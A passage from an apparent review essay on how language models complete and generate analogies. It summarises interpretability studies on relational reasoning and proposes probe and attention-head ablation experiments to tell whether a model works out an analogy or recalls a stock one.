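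Transferring properties between concepts with similar vectors doesn't explain how a model excludes the properties that don't belong in an analogy. If the sun and the nucleus had nearly identical vectors, the model would infer that the nucleus is yellow and hot as well as massive. Gentner's theory was meant to explain why people don't draw that conclusion. Chairs and sofas are alike in most ways, so Gentner would probably call a comparison between them ordinary similarity rather than analogy.

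### From completing an analogy to writing one

None of these experiments asked a model to write an explanatory analogy.

| Study | What counts as an analogy | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Word pairs with one relation, or stories with a shared theme | A word or a choice |
| Opiełka and colleagues | Word pairs with one relation | A word or a choice |
| *When Models Know More Than They Say* | Stories with one proverb, or parallel phrases | Scores for candidates |
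| Minegishi and colleagues | Two sets with matching relations | One item |
| Xu and colleagues | Things that share properties | One property |

These results may apply to generation because anyone who explains the atom through the solar system still has to pair electrons with planets. A model that can carry a relation from one word pair to another has part of the ability this requires. But the prompts supply the items to compare, so the experiments can't show how a model would find a source. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, also notes that most detailed analyses involve small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests.

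Writing a longer answer may even use different parts of the model than writing a short one. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two images with the same pattern, such as small-large-small, and asked which of two others belonged with them. One option had the same pattern with new shapes, and the other had the old shapes in a different pattern. In open models, a few attention heads strongly influenced whether a direct answer followed the pattern. When the models reasoned step by step, they could reach the same answer without relying on those heads. An explanatory analogy is also a long text, and the model can use each sentence to produce the next, so those heads may matter much less for an explanation than for a direct answer.

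An internal study of analogy generation could start with the model's choice of source. Researchers could prompt a model to "explain the atom using an analogy" and train a probe on its activations to predict the source before the model names it. They could then replace the activations for "solar system" with those for "Saturn and its rings". If the model is working out a mapping, the rest of the explanation should change to match, with the nucleus as Saturn and the electrons as pieces of the rings. If it names Saturn but then describes planets orbiting the sun, it is more likely repeating a stock explanation.

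Researchers could next test the mapping by disabling the attention heads that seem to carry relations and, for comparison, an equal number of random heads. People could then rate the explanations without knowing which heads were off. If the relational heads matter, disabling them should produce more false pairings but leave the writing fluent. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues included a layer analysis in their study of diversity, but a test of mapping would need interventions like these. Researchers could use an open model with searchable training text and test analogies for both the atom and an invented machine. If disabling the heads spoiled the analogies for the machine but not the one for the atom, the model was probably recalling the atom's analogy to the solar system and working out the analogies for the machine.
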